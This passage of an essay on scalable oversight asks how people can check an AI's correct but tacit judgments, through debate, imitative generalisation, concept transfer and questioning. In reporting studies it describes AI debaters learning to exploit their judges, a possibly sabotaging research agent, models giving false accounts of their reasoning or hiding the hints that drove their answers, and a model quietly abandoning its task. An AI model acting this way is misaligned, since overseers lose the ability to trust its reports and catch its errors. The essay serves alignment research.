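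The essay also considers letting the opponent set a test. If a debater claims to know that a huge number has no factors in some range, the opponent can multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of the debater about the product. Because the opponent knows the answer, it can catch a debater that is only pretending to be able to tell. This works only if the opponent can produce problems that look just like the real one and whose answers it knows, and the essay gives examples where that is infeasible. The copy could also say that it doesn't know. For a learned judgment, the natural substitute is a past case whose outcome the claimant hasn't seen, but that tests the claimant's skill instead of its argument.

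### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed new debate rules to stop obfuscated arguments from winning. One debater, Alice the prover, makes claims and splits them into smaller ones. The other, Bob the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on each other.
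3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability was too high, too low or about right. She gains if his new probabilities bear her out and loses if they point the other way.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it. In the last round a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Bob can answer the 100-step argument without finding the error. He can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each step a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. If Alice picks a step at random and says that Bob rated it too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so she averages zero. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is.

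The main theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of rounds, and let ρ be a number, explained below, that measures how fragile Alice's argument is. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is no more fragile than ρ allows, she can guarantee herself an average payoff of at least

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever Bob does. And whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can hold her average payoff to

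P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small error that Bob can shrink by computing more. So she does best by answering correctly. The cost of Bob's strategy grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split, so Alice has to split claims into a few pieces at a time, not 100.

The condition on fragility is called stability. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability of

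ρ × ε

of being wrong, however the errors fall together. (Chen, Li and Xun found a mistake in how the original theorem defined this, and the version of July 2026 corrects it.) If 100 steps all have to be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a certain error in the conclusion. Splitting the steps two at a time doesn't help. Then ρ is 2 at each of seven splits, and it takes on the order of 2⁷ = 128 debates to get a useful signal, about as many as with random checks.

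An argument from many separate pieces of evidence does much better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Out of 600 studies, 400 are favourable, and 100 of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. That is a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4.

These rules protect against lies whether or not an argument is stable. But when it isn't stable, Alice may lose even though she is right. An overseer who uses the rules would therefore reject some true claims, and a loss for Alice doesn't mean her claim was false.

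### Is a learned judgment stable?

Some arguments from long experience are stable. Suppose again that 370 of 400 earlier experiments with a certain setting broke down. The claim that most of them did holds unless 170 of the 370 records are wrong, so ρ is about 2.2, better than in the drug example. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plainer account of the method, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) give the general result that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They add that someone must have reason to think the evidence is independent, and they ask whether a human judge could tell. If one laboratory produced all 370 records with the same faulty code, their number gives no extra protection. Alice also still has to defend the subclaim that the new experiment belongs with the old ones.

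A model that uses tacit skill to weigh hundreds of faint features may be very stable, since no single feature decides the outcome. But the debate has to end with a small claim that a person can judge. Here the small claims would be like "this nameless feature makes failure slightly more likely", which a person without the model's experience can't judge either. So even a stable hunch doesn't meet the theorem's assumption that Alice can break her claim down into things people can judge.

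Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, she wrote that the new rules don't solve the examples in her original post. She again cited translation learned without paired texts as something debaters could know without a compact, stable argument for it. She also acknowledged that the honest debaters in her own experiments may have argued badly and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

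In the same discussion, Irving named another condition, that Bob have roughly the same learned instincts as Alice, as he would if both were copies of one model. If Alice is much stronger, she can make arguments that he can't defend against. This condition partly helps with unexplained claims, because an opponent with the same instincts would share the hunch, although the judge still wouldn't.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with these rules. Alice and Bob were both versions of a language model with about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and they debated multiple-choice questions about long texts. Larger models stood in for the human judge. The training did not produce truthful reasoning, and the debaters settled into strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size doesn't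 fully explain this result and that ordinary training may not find the honest strategy that the theory predicts. They may be right, but an experiment with models this small is weak evidence about much larger ones.

### The judges have to be good enough

Even perfect rules depend on the people who make the final decisions. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The developer trains the agent through debate, keeps training it while it works, and uses it only where a few mistakes can't do great harm.

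One premise is "good human input". Random mistakes by judges should average out over many debates, so the danger is mistakes that are all in the same direction. People can't judge every debate, so the developer would also need a model that accurately imitates human judges. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges on questions with known answers, such as mathematics, but warn that good results may not carry over to questions nobody can check. They expect this premise to be among the hardest to establish.

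Unexplained claims are a particular problem for debate. If judges tend to favour whichever side gives reasons, they'll make the same mistake whenever a correct hunch is up against a fluent argument, so their errors won't average out. Training would then teach a model to drop its accurate hunches or invent arguments for them.

Buhl and colleagues list a related doubt, that some truths may be knowable "only" through rules of thumb learned from many examples. They treat this mainly as a limit on which questions debate can answer, and they worry more about false claims that sound compelling. That priority is sensible for safety, but an overseer who wants to use an AI's research judgment could find that the limit excludes many of the questions she most wants to ask. Buhl and colleagues also note that training could be slow if models find it hard to turn such knowledge into deductive arguments.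 Overall, they judge that the case they sketch is not very strong with current techniques.

### What experiments have measured

Most early experiments used long reading passages that only the debaters could see. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates with limited access to the text didn't make judges more accurate. With fuller access, Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, however, that the researchers had assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

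Winning these debates depended largely on finding the right passage. An honest debater could quote the sentence that settled the question, which a system with only a hunch can't do. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate didn't reliably beat judges who answered alone.

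*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without hiding information from the judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judge also heard the proposer defend its solution without a critic. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, and scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

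| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic (points) | Judge checked the solution itself: no critic → critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

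The last column covers a reviewed set of cases in which the judge's verdict was right. Part of the first gain came from how the researchers worded the judge's instructions. With simpler wording, the gain fell to 7.3 points. The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

Debate helped in three of the five pairs of critic and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the criticism. These differences may explain why debate helped only some pairs, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument changed almost nothing, though they might still be useful in training.

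The critic may well have an advantage when a claim is tacit, but the judge has nothing to check. A critic of a program can offer an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through it. But if a critic only senses that an experiment will fail, the judge has to decide whether to take the critic's word for it. Elasky and colleagues hope debate will help with experimental design, where a critic might point out a hidden assumption, but they didn't test this.

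*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three short turns each, with no hidden text to quote. In the main debate experiment, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

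Debate did correct false beliefs, but the judges' accuracy of 57.6% wasn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining their answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%. Results were mixed for AI judges that the researchers didn't instruct to hold a particular belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Like someone judging a hunch, these judges mostly had to decide which account sounded right. But unlike someone defending a hunch, the debaters could give reasons, and they were arguing about facts that somebody has written down.

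Carro and colleagues also review attempts to train models through debate. Wells and colleagues (2026) improved a model's mathematics this way, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less of this exploitation than a standard method based on AI feedback.

### Tasks closer to tacit judgment

Of the debates people have held, the 2020 debates on physics problems come closest to a dispute over tacit skill. The honest debaters had no document to quote, and part of what they knew was a feel for which approach would work. The dishonest debaters did well in these debates.

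Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the safety case sketch, has proposed a test that comes closer still. Two debaters would argue over whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. They can see the book's proof, but the judge can't. A liar may offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics can't show which one the book uses. The debaters have to argue about which proof is more natural or clear, which Pfau compares to "research taste". He wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like here.

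The pairs of research ideas that Mule and colleagues collected, described earlier, would make another good test. The results are known, so researchers could score the judges, and nobody could settle a debate by quoting a passage. If judges who heard a debate picked the better idea more often than judges who saw only the model's choice and past success rate, the arguments would have helped. If they did worse, the overseer would be better off seeing only the choice and the success rate.

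## Putting learned patterns into words that a person can check

When a correct hunch comes without an argument, writing down the pattern behind it can also help the overseer, because she can then apply the pattern herself. Bird field guides, for example, condense many observers' experience into descriptions that a beginner can use to identify a bird without taking anyone's word for it. Researchers have proposed searching for a similar guide to whatever a neural network could learn from its data. Whether this can work depends on how much of the network's skill would fit into a text and whether anyone could judge the text as a whole.

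### Searching for a text that helps people predict

Christiano set out the idea in 2020 as "learning the prior", and Barnes later explained a simpler version under the name imitative generalisation. Suppose an overseer has a large set of past cases, D, each with a description x and a known outcome y, such as the plan for an experiment and whether the experiment failed. She wants predictions for new cases, D′, that differ somewhat from the old ones. The usual method is to train a network on D and run it on D′, but the network may learn a pattern that holds only in D. A person who studied the old cases could judge for herself which patterns are believable, but D may contain billions of cases, too many for a person to study.

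The proposal is therefore to search for a text, z, that tells her what she would have learned from D. The search needs two judgments from people. Prior(z) is how plausible they find the text before seeing any data, and P(y | x, z) is how likely they would think outcome y in case x if they took the text as true. The best text is the one that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over all the cases in D. This follows from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of z given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to each outcome in turn. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. So the winning text is the one a person would think most probable if she could take account of every old case, although nobody ever has to consider more than one case at a time.

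People can't rate every combination of text and case, so models imitate them:

1. People judge a sample of texts and cases, usually by comparing two at a time, because few of us can put a number on plausibility. Models learn to imitate these judgments.
2. A search uses the models' scores to find the best text, z*. As it reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those too, and the models learn from the new judgments.
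3. People read z* and use it to predict a random sample of the new cases.
4. Another model learns to imitate these predictions and handles the rest of D′.

A person uses a text to apply lessons from the old cases to the new ones, so no model has to do this. The last model only imitates her on more cases of the same kind.

Barnes's example is a set of dog photos in which every husky happens to be on snow. In the new photos, some huskies are on grass. Two rules fit the old photos equally well:

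- a husky is a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf;
- if the bottom half of the photo is mostly white, the dog is a husky.

A network may well learn the rule about white pixels. People find that rule absurd, even if they have never seen a husky. Suppose they think the rule about fluffy dogs is 1,000 times as plausible. The sum over the photos is the same for both rules, so the fluffy-dog rule scores higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9. People who read that rule then correctly label a photo of a husky on grass.

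The data can also outweigh people's sense of what is plausible. Suppose an odd rule is correct, and on three of the old photos it gives the correct label a probability of 90%, while the sensible rule gives it 5%. Each photo then raises the odd rule's score relative to the sensible rule's by log 18, or about 2.9, so three photos are enough to make up a deficit of 6.9. So a correct pattern found by an AI system can win even if it looks strange. But if the old cases don't separate two rules, people's sense of plausibility alone decides between them, and a strange but correct rule loses.

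Training a system to explain its predictions, and penalising explanations that sound fishy, would be simpler, but nothing would tie the explanations to how the system reached its predictions. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are often unreliable. Imitative generalisation avoids this problem because people make predictions from the text z, and z gets a low score if they predict badly, however convincing it sounds. The text doesn't have to describe what happened inside any network.

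### Judging a text that is too long to read

A few pages of written instructions would rarely let a person match a network on a hard task. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the dog photos from such instructions, which would have to explain how to find edges and shapes pixel by pixel. Christiano therefore allowed z to be as large as a library. A model would produce any passage on request, and two debaters could cite passages to help a person with a particular case. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an essay on the proposal's difficulties, gives a fairly hopeful assessment of this part, since someone labelling a photo needs only the passages about dogs like the one in it.

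According to the essay, it is much harder to see how anyone could judge the plausibility of the whole library. If z consists of 1,000 independent statements and a person is 99% sure of each, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If the statements are either all true or all false, the probability is 99%. The answer depends on how the statements are related, but a person can think about only a few at once.

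Irving hoped that people could calculate the probability of the whole library from their judgments of small groups of statements. He also saw that this is difficult, because a language model can turn a sentence about huskies into "Ripe tomatoes are usually red" through a long series of small changes in wording. The first and last sentences are unrelated, but each sentence is closely related to many others near it, so there is no natural place to divide the library into separate groups.

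*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that small groups of statements can also mislead. The statements "the die shows 1 or 2", "it shows 1 or 3" and "it shows 1 or 4" each have a probability of 1/2. Any two of them are true together with a probability of 1/4, and so are all three. If the last statement is changed to "it shows 2 or 3", the probabilities of the single statements and the pairs stay the same, but all three can no longer be true together. A dishonest debater could therefore give a judge accurate pairwise judgments that support a false conclusion about the whole.

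Defenders of the proposal reply that the search doesn't need an absolute number, because when a change affects one statement, a person only has to judge whether it made the text more or less believable. They add that no better starting point is available, because people with AI help could adopt the network's prior if they came to trust it more than their own. Comparing versions makes the job easier mainly when few other statements bear on the one that changed, and Irving's example suggests that a great many may.

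Another risk is that z will have to be about as large as the network. About a year after his proposal, Christiano wrote that he had moved away from a library and thought z would have to reflect the network's structure. Irving expects much the same. Barnes had suggested a mixture, in which z is a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, such as dogs' ears. The blind person could then use the parts for ears, tails and coats without following the calculations inside them. The notes might be wrong. Someone could label the snow detector "husky", and the network would fit the old photos just as well, but a person could notice that the "husky" signal didn't depend on ears, tail or coat.

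At that point the proposal closely resembles interpretability research, which tries to find out what the parts of a trained network do. Barnes notes that researchers who built a visual catalogue of such parts learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. But she also said in an interview that nobody had a version of imitative generalisation that seemed likely to work, only something that looked like the right direction.

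A long text might also hide something harmful. One commenter worried that the search would find passages that don't look like human writing but raise the score. Christiano answered that z will stay readable because its only purpose is to help a person predict, and that the models imitate people and never learn to fit the outcomes directly. This rules out some tricks, but the text could still contain a false statement that none of the old cases tests. If a guide to dogs has a wrong rule about a breed that doesn't appear in D, the mistake doesn't lower the guide's accuracy score. Only people's judgment of the whole guide could catch it, and that is the judgment they find hardest to make.

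The model that handles the remaining new cases could cause harm even if the text were perfect. Suppose it learns from N human answers and then answers 10N questions, with a 1 in 10N chance of giving a catastrophic answer each time. It has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only good average behaviour and that rare failures need a separate remedy.

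### How much of a preference fits into criteria?

Nobody has yet run the full search, but researchers have measured how much predictive skill is lost when they replace a trained model with written criteria. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, did this for human preferences. The team, led from Stanford University, collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields, together with records of how people had received them. The records show, for example, whether a project accepted a programmer's change, whether a conference accepted a paper and how many readers voted for a story. They divided these into 42 prediction tasks and compared three models:

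- The program model uses only checks that a computer can run, such as how many failing tests a code change repairs.
- The rubric model adds criteria in words, such as whether a programmer's message says what changed and why. A language model reads each text and scores it on every criterion.
- The fully trained model reads the text itself, usually along with the criterion scores, and learns from examples which texts people preferred.

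The program and rubric models also learn from examples, but only how to combine the scores. The difference in accuracy between the fully trained model and the rubric model is the articulability gap. Spangher and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen one that people did not prefer. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

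(AUC of rubric model − 0.5) / (AUC of fully trained model − 0.5).

The rubric model scored 0.665 and the fully trained model 0.792 at predicting readers' votes on a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts. The criteria therefore captured about 57% of the fully trained model's gain over chance (0.165 / 0.292, with chance at 0.5).

Perhaps the researchers just didn't find enough criteria. To estimate what they had missed, they used capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If nearly every animal in a new catch belongs to a known species, few unknown ones probably remain. Here the "animals" are criteria that AI systems propose in repeated rounds. Let G be the improvement in AUC from the latest round, and let μ be the fraction of its proposals that were new. The estimate of what all further rounds could add is at most

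G × μ / (1 − μ).

If 20% of the proposals were new and the round raised the AUC by 0.004, further searching should add no more than 0.001. On the story task, going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated ceiling was 0.668. The estimate assumes that a search tends to find the most useful criteria first. The researchers tested this assumption by stopping seven searches early, at a total of 30 points, and the later gains never exceeded the estimate. But the estimate covers only what automatic searches of this kind would find, and no expert wrote a rubric for the study. An experienced editor might know a criterion that the AI systems would never propose.

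The fully trained model might also have an unfair advantage if it picks up clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day someone posted a story. The researchers removed or corrected for the clues they found. On the story task, this lowered the trained model's score from 0.79 towards an estimated 0.73. With that figure and the 0.668 ceiling for the criteria, the gap is about 27% of the predictable preference. The paper gives 34–43% for this task, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the method of correction.

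| Field | Preference that programs and rubrics capture | Results on single tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | at least 85% | gaps of 8–28% |
| Mathematics | at least 85% | gaps of 8–26% |
| Law and journalism | at least 85% | – |
| Humour | 61–85% | about 85% captured for votes on jokes |
| Peer review | 61–85% | 64% captured for prizes, 61% for acceptance, 58% for citations |
| Creative writing | 61–85% | 57% captured for votes on stories, no gap for best-of lists |

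The middle column is best read as a summary of each field. It can't hold for every task, since a coding task with a gap of 28% has only 72% of its preference captured. The result for jokes surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest things to put into words.

The criteria captured the most when experts picked a few winners and the least when crowds voted. Gaps also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to a community, but they did not test that explanation directly.

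### Written criteria may still need tacit skill

An overseer who insists on explicit criteria loses some accuracy. Spangher and colleagues compared a rubric model with a fully trained model on 16 tasks that involved picking the winner people had chosen from a group of texts. The fully trained model did better on 13 of them. When the two models disagreed about which paper was likely to be highly cited, the fully trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the rubric model. For answers on a mathematics site, it was right 1.4 times as often.

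But these models predict what people like, which may not be what is true. On the mathematics site, automatic checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Written criteria, such as whether the argument is brief and clear, reached 0.65 to 0.66. So a model could get better at predicting acceptance without getting better at recognising correct mathematics. An overseer who wants to know whether an experiment will fail would need to test the written criteria on experiments with known results.

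Spangher and colleagues also don't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. They tried to rule out other explanations, such as weak AI judges, poor wording and too few criteria, and a gap remained, but it could have a cause they didn't think of. They trained the full model only once per task, and the uncertainty is large on the smallest tasks. Two reviewers who described what the texts with the largest gaps had in common mentioned clear writing, surprise and novelty, but often found it difficult to describe these qualities further.

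Writing a preference down as a criterion doesn't always let a person check it. One of the strongest criteria for jokes was "virality/shareability", and one for stories was whether the rhythm holds when someone reads them aloud. An AI judge can score texts on these, but it uses its own unexplained skill to do so. An overseer who reads the rhythm criterion learns what the judge is looking for, but she can't check the score unless she has an ear for rhythm herself. She can check a rule like "no test that used to pass now fails" by running the tests. Because some of the written criteria can't be checked this way, 85% is probably too generous for her purposes.

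### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People may also learn a machine's pattern without anyone putting it into words. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players lack.

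AlphaZero considers many possible continuations of a game and picks one. At each position, its neural network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a direction v in this space of numbers along which the line it chose always scores at least as high as a worse line it considered:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers for the chosen and the worse line. (These z's are unrelated to the text z above.) Among all directions that meet these conditions, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most entries at zero. Each direction is a candidate for a concept, and positions that satisfy the same conditions are examples of it.

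To find concepts that someone could learn, the researchers taught each candidate concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by showing it examples, then tested that version on new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's own games didn't account for them better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

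| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and the method doesn't produce descriptions. The researchers described one concept themselves, roughly as "piece manoeuvres that span the board", but warned that such labels oversimplify. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as Polanyi's medical student learns to recognise a disease by seeing cases.

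One puzzle shows what they had to learn. A grandmaster moved his bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The detour helps White, although it looks like a waste of time. With Black's pawn on h6, White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out better, but without the pawn there, the same sacrifice loses. An expert can follow this line move by move, which gives the single decision something close to a derivation, but there is no such derivation for the general idea that connects this puzzle to the others.

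The evidence that the grandmasters learned these ideas is promising but thin. Only four took part, and no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the players may just have learned to expect strange moves. The researchers did make this comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions. The test also counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, so it measured whether the players had come to agree with AlphaZero. That is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero's results show its strength, but in a field without such results, people might be learning a machine's mistakes. A non-expert overseer would gain little from studying the puzzles herself. At most, she could ask experts to study them and see whether their performance improved.

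### Murmurations: from a classifier to a conjecture

Mathematicians did manage to state a pattern exactly in the case of murmurations. The pattern concerns elliptic curves, which are given by certain cubic equations such as

y² + y = x³ − x.

Number theorists want to know how many solutions such an equation has in whole numbers and fractions. A curve with finitely many has rank 0, and one with infinitely many has rank 1, 2 or more. No proven method finds the rank of every curve. It is much easier to count solutions "modulo p", which means pairs of numbers from 0 to p − 1 for which both sides leave the same remainder after division by the prime p. If N is this count plus one extra solution "at infinity", then

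aₚ = p + 1 − N

measures how far the count is from what one would expect. The curve above has 16 solutions modulo 11, so N is 17 and a₁₁ is −5.

He, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Murmurations* that they came across the pattern after training a simple classifier to predict a curve's rank from its values of aₚ for many primes. The classifier distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with 96.1% precision, and rank 1 from rank 2 with 99.9% precision. This meant that curves of different rank have systematically different lists of aₚ, so a natural next step was to compute the average list for each rank.

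They grouped curves by whether the rank is even or odd and by conductor, a whole number that measures how complicated a curve is. They then averaged aₚ over each group S:

m(p) = (1 / |S|) × Σ aₚ(E),

where the sum runs over the curves E in the group, counting curves with identical values of aₚ once. The averages rise and fall in waves as p increases. For conductors between 200 and 400, the average at p = 13 is 0.77 for even rank and −2.26 for odd rank. At p = 53 it is −1.48 for even rank and 1.51 for odd. Mathematicians expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions and therefore lower values of aₚ, but they didn't expect the averages to swap places.

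Anyone can check this pattern by downloading the curves from a public database and computing the averages, without knowing how the classifier works or trusting the people who trained it. Yang-Hui He and colleagues also looked at curves with conductors from 5,000 to 10,000, from 10,000 to 20,000 and from 20,000 to 40,000. These groups have no curves in common, but the peaks and crossings fall in the same places once the plots are scaled to the same width, so the waves are very unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

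People contributed a great deal to the discovery of murmurations. Yang-Hui He and colleagues say that the key step was choosing how to represent the curves and how to average them, not training a complex model. More sophisticated tools also detect the waves, but a signal that number theorists already knew about dominates their output. *Murmurations* quotes experts who thought someone could have spotted the pattern in data from the 1950s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a half-joking "Birch Test", which requires a mathematical discovery by AI to be automatic, interpretable and non-trivial. Its reason for requiring interpretability is that "accuracy without interpretation is an oracle, and an oracle is not mathematics". Murmurations are non-trivial by this test, but their discovery was not automatic because it depended on human work.

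Proofs have come more slowly, and mostly for related objects. Nina Zubrilina proved an exact formula for the waves in modular forms, a larger family of functions that includes those attached to elliptic curves. Alex Cowan noted in *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) that no theorem, conjecture or even rough prediction yet accounted for the original observation about elliptic curves themselves. Cowan derived a version of the pattern by assuming several unproved conjectures.

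Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland then proved a partial result without such assumptions in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025). They sorted curves by height, which depends on the size of the numbers in the curve's equation, because averages over curves sorted by conductor are very hard to handle. With this sorting, the waves disappear unless one first averages each curve's values over a range of primes. Their theorem also uses values at whole numbers with no small prime factors, instead of at primes alone. They conjectured an exact formula for primes, and the theorem is most of the evidence for it.

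*Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (Kumar, 2026) extends a partial result that averages over all whole numbers instead of only primes. The result still holds when the range of numbers in the average shrinks by a factor of almost X^(3/10), where X is the limit on the height. Kumar thinks that getting from there to primes would probably be extremely difficult. As of November 2026, the full formula for elliptic curves was still a conjecture.

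The pattern is now an exact statement with strong numerical support, and mathematicians have proved versions of it that differ from the one first observed. These results don't certify the classifier that led to the pattern. They give little support for its verdict on any particular curve, because the pattern describes averages over thousands of curves. Some researchers think that a classifier of this kind mostly computes something close to a weighted sum from the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which dates from the 1960s and relates a curve's rank to its values of aₚ.

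## Questioning a claimant who cannot show the basis

An overseer who has no argument or written pattern to check can still question the system. But when asked "How do you know?", the system may describe a method it didn't use. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. It ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other worked out that the last digit was 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

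The researchers think the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it had to find its own way of adding. Claude is in a similar position to the people in Lazarus and McCleary's experiment, who anticipated the shocks correctly and then named the wrong syllables.

The wrong account does no harm here, because carrying the 1 is a valid way to reach 95 and anyone can check it. An explanation is valid if its steps establish the answer, and faithful if it describes what produced the answer. For a sum, a valid explanation is enough, even if it isn't faithful. But a forecast that an experiment will fail usually has no valid derivation. Suppose a system with a good record of such forecasts explains one by saying that the learning rate is too high. The record supports the forecast, but it supports the stated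 reason only if that reason helped produce the forecast.

Claude's explanations sometimes matched its computation. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, its explanation included working out the square root of 64, and the researchers could see that step inside the model. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts, and takes hours of human work. These cases therefore show that Claude sometimes gives false accounts of its reasoning, but they don't establish how often it does so.

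### How often stated reasons omit the cause

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. When Chen and colleagues did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

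Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Across 41,832 runs, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. By a keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their working notes but in only about 28.6% of the answers they gave the user, so an overseer who reads only the answer would usually miss it.

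These rates are rough, since Young had earlier sorted the same cases by three different methods and the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the test is too strict, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint, for example while checking its answer, without having relied on it. That seems right, and the problem is worse for tacit skill, because if a forecast rests on hundreds of faint features, any explanation short enough to read will leave most of them out.

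Young cites a result that is especially awkward for an overseer who wants to understand correct claims. When Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles, the model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined reasoning without planted hints, on tasks that required models to stay faithful to a source text. When GPT-4o departed from the source, its reasoning mostly discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. Claude more often argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it, as it did in 65.1% of its cases. A reader would at least see a reason for Claude's departure, but might not notice that Claude was no longer doing the task.

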